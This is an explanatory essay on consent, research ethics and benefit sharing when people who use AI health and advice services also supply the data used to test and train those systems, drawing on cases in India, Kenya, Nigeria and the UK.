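# Consent and Benefit Sharing When an AI System's Users Also Supply Its Test Data

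## How a deployed AI system turns its users into a source of data

Companies, charities and governments offer AI systems to people who have had little access to a doctor, a teacher or software in their own language. Examples include a text-message line for pregnant women, a tool for clinicians in Nairobi and a free chatbot subscription in India. Each use leaves a record, and the operators use these records to test and improve their systems, so the people who receive the service also supply its test data. Ethicists, lawyers and operators disagree about whether these people can claim something in return, such as a say for themselves or their community in how the records are used, a share of what the operator gains, or access to the product after the project ends.

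Interaction data are the records created when people use a deployed AI system, including messages, voice recordings, corrections, ratings, and what users did next. The deployment population consists of everyone who uses the system or is served by someone using it, so it includes a patient whose nurse consults a chatbot, even if the patient never uses it herself. An underserved group has little access to a particular service and therefore few alternatives to the AI system. Poverty is often the cause, but a well-paid engineer can also be underserved if no speech software handles her native language, even if she has access to every other service she needs. Some gaps in access are very wide. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) cites fewer than one agricultural adviser for every 750 farmers in India and for every 1,000 in Kenya.

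### One message, from the phone to the test set

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp line for families after hospital care in nine Indian states. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. One message, translated into English, reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) print the message and the result of testing their software on it in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*.

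Software handles each message to the line before a nurse does. A language model translates it into English (families write in seven languages, usually in Roman letters) and picks out the symptoms. Clinician-written rules then determine whether those symptoms amount to an emergency, given the service's profile of the woman, which might include her due date or her baby's age. The nurse sees the result, overrules it if it is wrong, and replies. This leaves a record of the message, the profile, the result and any correction.

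Operators usually remove names from such records before anyone studies them. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, describe how the Nigerian organisation HelpMum did this for two WhatsApp chatbots. The team deleted the columns that held user ID, phone number, name and location, kept the cleaned question-and-answer pairs, and concluded that nobody could re-identify the users. That conclusion is probably too strong, because deleting columns does not remove a name or village that a woman typed into her question, and the only cleaning steps the team lists are removing duplicates and normalising the text.

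Clinicians cannot grade every message, so the next step is to take a sample. Noora's team collected 769 real messages, and two staff clinicians independently labelled each one as an emergency or not. They agreed on 83%, and the team used the senior clinician's label for the rest. A commercial labelling firm could have graded more, but Noora's agreements with government forbid sending patient data to one.

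Other operators leave most of the grading to a second model. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a maternal-health assistant for WhatsApp users in India and had Google's Gemini Pro score its answers to 781 real questions on 13 criteria. Three maternal-health experts checked a smaller sample. Early versions of the automated grader agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because they marked advice that followed India's medical guidelines as wrong.

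The blood-pressure message was in the part of Noora's collection that the team used to test a new version of its software, and the new version missed the emergency. It correctly identified severe hypertension, but the rule for that symptom covered only women on the high-risk pregnancy list, and this woman was on the general health list. The remedy was for clinicians to widen the rule.

### Five uses of the same record

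An operator can use one message in five ways, and the arguments for consent or payment apply far better to some of them than to others.

1. Giving the service. The operator needs the message in order to answer it, and often needs earlier ones for context. Google's chatbot draws on the last 24 hours of chat even when the user has chosen a temporary one, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

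2. Watching for faults and harm. Noora's nurses correct the emergency flag as they work. Since June 2026 the new software has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them, and the nurses have marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms. Google continues this kind of use, human reviewers included, after a user switches off the setting that saves activity.

3. Evaluation. The operator measures how well a system works, on examples that somebody can grade. Noora's 769 messages and the 781 questions in India served this purpose.

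4. Training. The operator adjusts the model itself so that its answers come closer to a set of examples. HelpMum put chatbot logs into the training data for both its models, alongside web text and, for maternal health, guides that a doctor had compiled.

5. Releasing the data or publishing findings. Jha and colleagues publish their results but keep the users' questions private. Digital Green, a farm-advice non-profit, put a human-curated set of farming questions and answers online for anyone to download, as *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) records.

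Evaluation is easily confused with training, which changes a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. A message used in training leaves a trace spread across those numbers that nobody can simply remove. Evaluation doesn't change the parameters, so the message stays a separate record that the operator could find, delete or return, provided it has kept some link to the sender. Developers also have a technical reason to keep test data out of training, since a model will score too well on questions it has trained on.

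An operator that promises "evaluation only" may still use its users' messages to improve its product. Jagga and colleagues state that they train no model on patient data, but users' messages still change their system, because clinicians see the failures and write new rules, 48 of them since June. Google's reviewers rate answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models.

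Papers do not always report consent from the people who supply the data. Ajibade and colleagues report informed consent from the two physicians who rated the answers, both co-authors, but only anonymisation for the mothers whose questions were used in training.

### How a conversation becomes a reusable test item

A test item for a medical chatbot typically consists of a conversation that stops after a user's message, the task of writing the next reply, and a rubric in which a physician has set out what a good reply to this case requires. HealthBench Professional, which is built on clinicians' own queries, has 525 such items. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical AI systems, tested 22 models on every item eight times, producing 4,200 graded replies per model and more than 92,000 in total.

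None of that work involved the people who wrote the original messages or the service they wrote to. Each model writes its own reply, and the same rubric applies to all the replies. The clinician's judgement is the expensive part, and once it is written down, reusing it costs little more than the computing. An item from a service that closed in 2026 can test a model built in 2030.

Stored conversations are useful even without a rubric for each. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improvement. They cut each conversation off at a randomly sampled user message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and had another model count the bad replies. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of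 at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for prompts that OpenAI had kept because earlier models failed on them. Both collections came from real use, so the advantage probably comes from the ordinary mix of requests, which is hard for test writers to reproduce. But one kind of misbehaviour proved 21 times as common as the method had predicted.

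Test items become less useful as models improve. *InclusionMed* dropped three medical knowledge tests because models' scores had bunched near the top, and the general version of HealthBench because it no longer separated the models well. A test set in a language that developers have neglected should stay useful longer, since models have more left to learn in it and there may be no competing set. Test items also lose value if they leak into training data. Collis and colleagues used more than 2.2 million farmers' queries to prepare vetted questions and answers, including 5,000 pairs for the Indian state of Bihar, and withheld a separate test set for fear of such a leak.

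Deleting a chat history may not delete every copy of it. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it.

### What an underserved group's messages are worth to a developer

Much of the value of user data lies in its language. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, point out that AI models may lack information about the structure of lesser-used languages and about the health and needs of poorer people. Web text is a poor guide to how such people write on a phone. Noora's clinicians had to compile 745 ways patients phrase 184 symptoms, including "bachcha move nahi kar raha", a mix of Hindi and English that means a baby has stopped moving in the womb. Earlier work cited by Jagga and colleagues found that writing an Indian language in Roman letters could by itself lower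 a model's accuracy score by up to 24 points out of 100.

Deployment also exposes a system to conditions that its developer would not think to test. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) describes how Google took a system for detecting diabetic eye disease into clinics in Thailand. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, and it could not handle the poorer ones that the clinics produced, so overworked staff had to photograph patients again. One of the 21 AI researchers and innovators interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) described a system that had accuracy scores of 99% but was not very useful.

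Data on whether the woman went to hospital, and whether she and the baby were well, would be more useful than either, but few services have such data yet. Noora plans a randomised trial. Jha and colleagues have randomised results on how much people use their assistant, but they say that more use does not establish better health.

It is harder to say how much users' messages add in training. Physicians rated HelpMum's maternal-health model 4.9% higher than the model it started from, and its critical errors halved. The vaccination model got worse by 5.2%, and its critical errors nearly tripled. Neither result shows how much the users contributed, because their logs made up roughly a tenth of the vaccination data, and most of the rest was questions and answers that a model had generated from web pages.

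Developers can use substitutes for users' messages, but these also tend to be based on real messages. For MomConnect, a South African government service for mothers, Zhao and Samey, in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, used a model to analyze the length, slang and typical senders of about 4,000 real messages and then generate some 13,000 artificial ones. They published the artificial messages and trained on them, so the training data reflected how the mothers wrote but did not include their own words.

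### A real case and an invented one

Jha and colleagues describe a scripted chatbot that Nivi, a health-technology company, ran for pregnant women in India. The platform collected the questions that the script could not answer, and the researchers used 781 of them to evaluate a replacement. The replacement went live in January 2026, and from late February the platform assigned new users at random to the old system or the new one. Over their first 14 days, women with the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as the others and 1.74 times as many messages containing personal details, so improving the service also increased the amount of data it collected, including intimate data.

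In a hypothetical case, a health ministry offers 200,000 pregnant women a free AI assistant by text message, in a language with little online text. The funding lasts two years. The company that built the assistant keeps 3 million messages. Clinicians grade 5,000 of them as a test set, and the company uses 300,000 in training and sells the improved model worldwide.

Real services already run at this scale. PROMPTS, a text-message service for Kenyan mothers run by the charity Jacaranda Health, receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, and AI answers about 70% of them without a nurse. At that rate it would pass 3 million questions in about nine months. The Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* profile puts the cost at roughly $2.50 per mother, with Kenyan counties paying a tenth and philanthropy the rest. At that price the invented service would cost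 half a million dollars. The invented service's test set would be as large as the general HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes, but it would hold real conversations, whereas a model largely produced HealthBench's.

The women get free answers that many of them would otherwise have gone without, and some may reach a hospital in time because of one. The ministry gets a service it could not have staffed. The company gets a test set for every model it builds afterwards, a model that works in a new language, and the income from selling it. Its customers elsewhere get a better product.

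The average woman sends 15 messages. One or two go into training, and only one message in 600 becomes a test item, so her part in the company's gain is tiny. The gain comes from pooling everyone's messages. She also loses little when the money runs out, because by then she has probably given birth. The loss falls on women in the same districts who become pregnant in the third year. They speak the language that the model learned from their neighbours, and they may have to pay to use the model.

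## When does a deployment become research?

Whether anyone has to ask the women in that invented text-message service for permission depends largely on what the ministry and the company call their work. If grading 5,000 messages is research, an ethics committee will normally review the plan first and decide whether the women must consent. If it is quality improvement, which means measuring and adjusting a service to run it better, quite possibly nobody outside the project will review it.

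### How ethics rules draw the line

Most definitions of research go back to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress created the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease progress. The commission distinguished practice, which aims only at the patient's well-being and has a reasonable chance of success, from research, which tests a hypothesis to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". It wanted an ethics review of any activity with an element of research.

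Under the Common Rule, which most US federal agencies apply to the human studies they fund, research is a "systematic investigation" designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Whether an activity is research therefore depends largely on its purpose. A clinic that counts its missed emergencies to decide whether to retrain its nurses is not doing research under this definition, but a university team that makes the same count to learn whether chatbots miss emergencies is, even though the patients could not tell the difference. The rule counts a person as a human subject only if the investigator interacts with her or handles information that can identify her. A developer that removes names from messages before studying them may therefore be doing research without human subjects.

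| Activity | What the operator wants to know | Usual outside review | Usual consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Something that should hold elsewhere, such as whether AI triage catches more emergencies | Ethics committee | Asked for, unless the committee waives it |
| Quality improvement | Whether this service is getting better | Often none | The patient's general agreement to care |
| Product testing | Whether the product is good enough to release | A product regulator, if one has jurisdiction | Terms of use |
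| Routine monitoring | Whether something has gone wrong | None | None beyond the terms of use |

Regulators have had trouble with these boundaries. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported that 103 intensive care units in Michigan had cut infections sharply by getting doctors to follow a checklist of five simple steps, such as washing their hands. The organisers had treated the project as exempt from full review. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections disagreed, because the organisers had collected data to learn whether the method worked. After an outcry, the Office announced in early 2008 that hospitals could keep using the checklist and tracking infections without research review, and that a committee could probably have waived consent for the original project.

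Tests on interaction data are often both quality improvement and research. Noora's clinicians graded 769 messages to find faults in their own triage software, which is quality improvement, and then Jagga and colleagues published the results for others to learn from. Under US government guidance, the intention to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research. Even when a project is classed as research, patients may not be asked for consent. *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement* used the records of 261,192 people with HIV in Tanzania, and two ethics boards approved the work with a waiver of written consent.

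### One tool in Nairobi, studied twice

Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each of five stages in a visit (vital signs, history, tests, diagnosis and treatment plan). The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before going on.

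From January to April 2025, Penda gave this tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics and studied the results with OpenAI, covering more than 39,500 visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) call the work a quality improvement study. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where the clinician had it. Only about 39% of patients answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit. Among them, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

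A trial of almost the same tool, sponsored by the global health non-profit PATH, began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Treatment failed in 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and in 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may have cut the odds by nearly half or raised them slightly. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it was too small to establish a smaller effect.

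The two studies were more alike than their labels suggest. Korom and colleagues' study used random allocation, a comparison group, and graders who did not know the groups, and it aimed to guide other health systems. Together, these features fit the Common Rule's definition of research quite well. Amref Health Africa's ethics committee approved both studies, Kenya's national science commission licensed both as research, and OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) uses the phrase "quality improvement research project".

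The committee treated consent differently in the two studies, however. For the quality improvement study, it decided that patients need not agree to this study in particular, because they received the care they would have received anyway during the rollout, the data were routine, and the team removed identifiers. The trial included steps Penda would not otherwise have taken, such as research assistants in the waiting area and phone calls on days 3 and 14, and its team obtained written consent from every patient. The committee's decisions seem to have depended on whether the investigators did anything to patients for the study, and by that test they are consistent.

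Treating the work as a trial also added protections unrelated to consent. The trial team registered its plan in advance, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. In the quality improvement study, Penda's own quality team reviewed the safety reports.

### What the patients were told

Patients in the quality improvement study had agreed to Penda's general consent form. Korom and colleagues say the form covers follow-up calls and the use of de-identified records for research, but their description mentions neither AI nor OpenAI. Until 15 days after the rollout ended, patients could ask Penda to remove their records. Nobody did, but that tells us little unless the patients knew about the study. By contrast, the team specifically asked clinicians for explicit written consent before they filled in an anonymous survey, because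 such surveys were not part of their normal work.

In the trial, research assistants approached patients before the consultation and told them that a decision-support tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians. Adults signed for themselves, guardians signed for children, and patients aged 12 to 18 also gave assent. Nobody told patients whether their own clinician had the tool.

Consent probably did not determine whether the tool ran in either study. In the trial, it was switched on or off for each clinician, and Agweyu and colleagues describe no arrangement for turning it off when a patient declined. A patient who refused was apparently left out of the follow-up calls and the analysis, but the AI might still have read her notes. In the quality improvement study, patients had agreed to the general form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits, and the team left the other 11,664 out of its analysis.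 But Penda had built the tool to review every visit, so the notes from those visits very likely went to the model too.

The comparison group is a harder case because its patients' notes were sent to OpenAI only for evaluation, and the patients could not benefit from this during the visit. Their clinicians did not have the tool, but Penda ran it in what it called shadow mode. The model processed the notes, and Penda logged its warnings without showing them to the clinician. This let the team compare how often the two groups would have triggered a red warning. One patient in the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the model had issued several red warnings that nobody saw at the time. Korom and colleagues count this death among those the warnings might have prevented.

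That does not show that Penda wronged the patient. Before the study, nobody knew how far to trust the warnings, and without it the clinician would not have had a warning either. Still, once a system produces warnings about identifiable living patients, someone has to decide whether a person should monitor those warnings. An ethics committee is well placed to raise this question before the study starts, and patients might reasonably expect the consent form to address it.

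### What reached OpenAI, and what it was used for

OpenAI received patient information from the quality improvement study by two routes. The first was the live tool, which sent it clinicians' notes as they were written, in more than 8,000 model calls a day. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) lists what an earlier version could pass on: age, sex, vital signs, free-text notes, chronic illnesses, pregnancy history, test results, diagnosis and drugs. The second route was the research dataset. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which also funded it and took part in the analysis.

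Penda tried to keep names and phone numbers out of both the live tool and the research dataset, mostly by telling clinicians not to type them. When its data team checked the notes for the research dataset, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 and deleted them. The live tool answered within seconds, which left no time for such a check, so a few names may well have reached OpenAI's servers.

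Neither team reports training a model on the patients' records. Penda used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it and adapted it only through written instructions. Since March 2023, OpenAI's stated policy has been not to train on data customers send through its API unless they opt in.

During the first month, Penda also used live results and clinicians' feedback to adjust the warning thresholds and speed up the software, and OpenAI advised on development. OpenAI learned how well its models grade clinical notes. When GPT-4.1 and a second model, o3, regraded the visits, they agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1's score for the quality of the history was within one point of the physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians' scores were that close 78% of the time. A developer that can replace physician graders with a model saves a great deal of money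 on every later test, so it can gain from evaluation without any training.

OpenAI's part in the trial was smaller. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the design or analysis. Yet more of the trial's data will become public. Korom and colleagues will not release their records and plan to destroy them five years after publication. Agweyu and colleagues plan to put the notes, model replies, outcomes and expert scores from 2,000 visits, without identifiers, in a public repository within a year of publication. Any developer could then use them as a test set. The trial's patients had more say than those in Korom and colleagues' study, but the article's short account of the consent process mentions the AI tool and not the repository.

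### How much the three per cent can show

Of the 10,913 patients eligible for the trial, 322 (about 3%) declined. This does not show that nearly all users of AI services elsewhere would say yes, or that asking them is a formality.

The 3% figure probably understates reluctance even in Nairobi. The team counted people who were unwilling to take follow-up calls as ineligible, so they are among the 6,713 people it screened out before asking for consent. Most of the 6,713 were presumably excluded for ordinary reasons, such as coming for a vaccination, but the trial's flow chart does not list the reasons separately. A few months earlier, in mostly the same clinics, patients had not agreed to the general consent form in 22% of eligible visits. Some of them may never have seen the form, so 22% is not a refusal rate either. The gap between 3% and 22% suggests that patients' answers depend heavily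 on who asks, how, and for what.

The request was also easy to accept. Someone in the clinic asked for consent in person, just before the patient was due to see a clinician whose goodwill she might not want to risk. The tool advised a human who stayed in charge. Guardians signed for the 38% of patients in the final analysis who were under 18. None of this resembles a phone message asking a pregnant woman to let a foreign company keep her questions and build products from them.

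The trial is better evidence that asking for consent is possible. In twelve weeks the assistants obtained 10,591 written consents across 16 busy clinics, or about eight per clinic per day. That weakens the common claim that consent is impracticable in poor settings, at least where patients come in person and a funder pays for assistants. PROMPTS, the Kenyan text-message service, handles as many questions in a day as the trial obtained consents in three months, so it would need another method.

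### A test that a hospital called care

The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, avoided the research label in its work with DeepMind, Google's AI company. From late 2015 it gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to sudden kidney failure. The hospitals said that sharing the records was direct care, for which British practice treats a patient's consent as implied.

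In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law. DeepMind had used the records to test the app for safety before doctors relied on it, but the hospitals had not told patients enough about this, and patients would not reasonably have expected it. The regulator also doubted that the test needed so many records. It imposed no fine, and the Royal Free promised to correct its procedures and kept using the app. Powles and Hodson (2017) had argued in *Google DeepMind and Healthcare in an Age of Algorithms* that an app for kidney patients could hardly count as care for many of the people whose records were used, because they had never had kidney trouble, had moved away or had died.

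Streams applied a standard National Health Service formula to blood tests rather than using AI, and DeepMind did not train a model on the records. The fault lay entirely in testing. An operator that says "we only used the data for evaluation" is therefore making a distinction that did not help the Royal Free. However, the Royal Free's records carried names, while Penda's, with rare exceptions, did not.

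### Facebook's experiment and Meyer's defence

Facebook altered what people saw rather than only studying records. For a week in January 2012, it hid some of the cheerful or some of the gloomy posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to learn whether moods spread. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* that moods do spread, but very slightly, with users writing roughly one fewer emotional word per thousand.

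Nobody had asked the users for consent to the experiment. Kramer and colleagues wrote that accepting Facebook's data use policy amounted to informed consent, but journalists found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, a private company. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern. The experiment was undisputedly systematic and appeared in a scientific journal, but it received no outside ethics review because Facebook had carried it out.

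Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, defended this kind of work in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She argued that companies change their products all the time, usually without anyone knowing whether a change helps or harms. Facebook's feed was already filtering posts, and people disagreed about whether friends' good news cheers readers up or makes them envious. If a company may give everyone either version A or version B, then giving each version to half of them and comparing the results exposes nobody to anything worse, and it is the only one of the three options from which anyone learns. Meyer called the intuition that the test is worse the A/B illusion. She warned that if ethicists punish companies that test and publish, the companies will keep changing their products but stop studying the effects or stop publishing what they find.

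In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked 5,873 people across 16 studies to rate policies and experiments comparing them. In one scenario, a hospital director tries to prevent catheter infections by printing safety steps on doctors' badges, hanging them on posters, or randomly assigning patients to doctors with one or the other. People tended to rate the comparison as less appropriate than either policy alone.

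Meyer's argument is sound when the operator would have been entitled to impose either version on everyone. Penda's rollout meets this condition, since Penda could have given AI Consult to every clinician or to none, and giving it to half was no worse for patients. It is less clear that Facebook met it, because people would have protested if the company had announced that it would hide friends' happy news from everyone to affect their moods. The argument also doesn't cover data sharing that is part of neither version. Penda's shadow mode sent the notes of patients in the comparison group to OpenAI, which would not have happened if there had been no tool. Those patients faced a small privacy risk that existed only because of the comparison, and Meyer's argument gives no reason to skip asking for their consent to that part of the study.

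### Is every uncertain deployment an experiment?

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel argues that some effects of a new technology can be discovered only by putting it into use, because they depend on scale and on how people and institutions react. He therefore treats its introduction as an experiment on the people it reaches, whether or not anyone records the results, and concludes that the moral principles for experiments on people should apply to it.

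The earlier history of AI Consult fits this description. Penda introduced the first version in its clinics in February 2024, and its own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from that year, excluding patients who had opted out of research. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. If Penda's team had found harmful advice at the same rate, a sample of 100 would contain none only about three times in 10,000, so the two reviews must have used different criteria. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed, and many of the serious cases were matters of judgement.

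The panel also found that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk, which no laboratory test of the model could have revealed. The tool was already in routine use when those visits took place. Kenya's medical device regulator later decided that the tool was outside its scope, so no product regulator was checking it either.

Van de Poel does not require consent from every user, because a technology often affects whole populations and one person cannot avoid its effects by refusing. He instead sets out 16 conditions, which include monitoring, scaling up gradually, being able and willing to stop, informing the people affected, giving them some influence over the experiment, and approval by a democratically legitimate body. Vulnerable people should either be left out, receive extra protection, or stand to benefit particularly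 from the technology. The last option matters for underserved groups, because excluding all vulnerable people would deny the service to those with the fewest alternatives.

The usual objection is that this makes every new product research. A redesigned banking app, a new bus route and a change of school textbook all have effects that nobody can fully predict. If each counted as an experiment on its users, ethics committees would have too many cases to review, people would click through endless consent requests, and the word "research" would no longer distinguish the cases that need special care. The Belmont commission held that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested. Van de Poel can answer part of the objection, since he means only technologies with which people have little operating experience, and a bus route is not one of them. But little experience is a matter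 of degree, and he gives no clear cut-off.

The question of when a deployment becomes research rests on a disagreement about what research rules protect people from. One view is that they protect against conflicts of purpose. A doctor who wants to learn something may treat a patient differently from one who only wants to cure her, and consent guards against that. Uncertainty alone creates no such conflict, since every doctor works under uncertainty. The other view is that the rules protect against unknown risk, which is no smaller when a clinic has no interest in publishing. Both concerns are legitimate, but they call for different remedies. Consent is a reasonable response to conflicting purposes, which appear when an operator sends a developer notes that aren't needed for the patient's care, randomises people, or phones them to collect outcomes. Consent offers rather little protection against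 unknown risk, because a user cannot weigh a danger that the operator has not yet discovered, and monitoring by someone who can halt the service offers more.

The Belmont commission similarly recommended formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage, to establish whether they are safe and effective. Penda in effect did this, but only after a year of routine use. AI tools also return to the early stage repeatedly because their underlying models change, and Penda's software makes it easy to replace one model with another. The quality improvement study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and the trial used one from May 2025, which is why Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark". If a clinic changes the model again, it will have a tool that neither study tested, and under the usual definitions it can make the change without asking a committee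 or a patient.

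## What valid consent asks of a single user

When an operator asks for permission, a user's yes is valid only if it meets certain conditions. Doctors and ethicists worked out most of them after the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the three standard conditions, which are that the person is able to decide, has adequate information and chooses freely. European data protection law adds that consent covers a specific purpose and that the person can withdraw it. Adults who text a pregnancy line can nearly always decide for themselves, so the conditions in doubt are disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, specificity and withdrawal. All five are hard to meet in the invented text-message service, where the company keeps 3 million messages from 200,000 women, tests on 5,000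 of the messages and trains on 300,000.

### Disclosure: what chatbot companies tell people

Disclosure means telling a person, before she decides, who will keep her messages, what they will use them for, how long they will keep them and how she can refuse. The large chatbot companies publish most of this, but scatter it across many places. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. OpenAI spread the relevant facts over six documents. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, and the only notice was in the chatbot itself.

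The table gives the main settings. It draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's Gemini notice, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) and, for Meta's American users, a report by Briceño (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

| Service | How a user keeps chats out of training | Limits |
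|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Covers new conversations only; voice and the coding tool Codex have separate settings |
| Claude | Turn off the model-training setting | Chats stay in models that Anthropic has already trained |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use temporary chats | Gemini stops saving chat history; the setting does not cover anonymised data made from chats |
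| Meta AI | Objection form in the EU; no opt-out in the US | Anyone in a private chat can share its messages with the AI |

Some limits of the opt-out are easy to miss. A ChatGPT user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer may send the entire conversation into training. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, found that at least two of five providers let a feedback click override the opt-out without warning the user. OpenAI describes its switch as a choice about training, but Williams and colleagues also used conversations for testing. They replayed 1.3 million conversations from people who had left their data available for improvement to test an unreleased model. A user could read OpenAI's description without learning that her chat might be used this way.

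Disclosures also go out of date. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Terms of (Ab)Use* that the terms of all six chatbots they examined let the company change the service without notice. A user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had started keeping a dated record of privacy settings because updates kept resetting them. Other users are never asked in the first place. Nyambura Kogi, who chairs an association of women drivers in Kenya, told TechCabal's *Are AI assistants active on your smartphone without real consent?* that Gemini had simply appeared on her two phones and she could find no way to disable it.

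A woman who texts the invented service sees none of these menus. Her ministry is the company's business customer, and business customers usually get better terms, such as the opt-in rule for OpenAI's API. But the ministry makes that choice, so she learns about it only if the ministry or the company sends her its own notice.

### Understanding, and how much of it she needs

People agree to many things they don't understand, and little schooling is only part of the reason. Tam and colleagues (2015) pooled three decades of research on clinical trials and found that about 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw, but only 52% understood that their treatment would be chosen at random. Some individual studies found much lower figures. *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* cites studies in which 10% of Gambian mothers and 20% of Ghanaian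 women had a good grasp of what a placebo is. According to a review cited in *Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial*, up to 79.9% of African trial participants did not understand some key parts of what they had agreed to.

Better explanations help people understand what they are consenting to. Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015), in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, randomised 311 adults who were eligible for a malaria trial to either the standard consent procedure or a multimedia tool with spoken explanations. A computer tested their understanding that day and at four visits over the next 28 days, asking the questions aloud so that nobody needed to read. The median score on the first day was 64% with the tool and 40% without it. People who used the tool were also much less likely to see their score fall by half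 over the 28 days (hazard ratio 0.22). Schooling made no independent difference to the scores.

A median of 64% still means that half the people who used the tool got more than a third of the questions wrong. These people were in a clinic with staff at hand, whereas a voice message can't detect when its listener is confused.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent is a waiver. The person sets aside an expectation she is otherwise entitled to hold, and she needs to understand that expectation rather than every technical detail. On this view, a pregnant woman using the system doesn't have to learn what a model parameter is. She probably expects that only the people answering her messages will read them. She needs to know three things, all easier to understand than a placebo: that other people will read some of her messages, that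 a company will build and sell products based on them, and that she will get the same answers if she says no.

Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversation felt private. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The wording of a consent request can also affect the answer. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one participant said "I would opt out of this" on first seeing a training setting, then read a description that matched ChatGPT's and decided to keep sharing. The description may have informed that person or only persuaded them. The phrase "Improve the model for everyone" gives users a reason to agree without mentioning why they might refuse.

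Operators can also spread the explanation out, which is known as staged consent. In the invented service, the first text would explain only how the line works. A voice message a week later would cover testing, and the request to train a commercial model could wait until after the birth. The Gambian team's repeated tests confirmed that people forget, so a reminder is useful in any case. The delay also avoids asking a frightened woman to do a company a favour while she waits to hear about her blood pressure.

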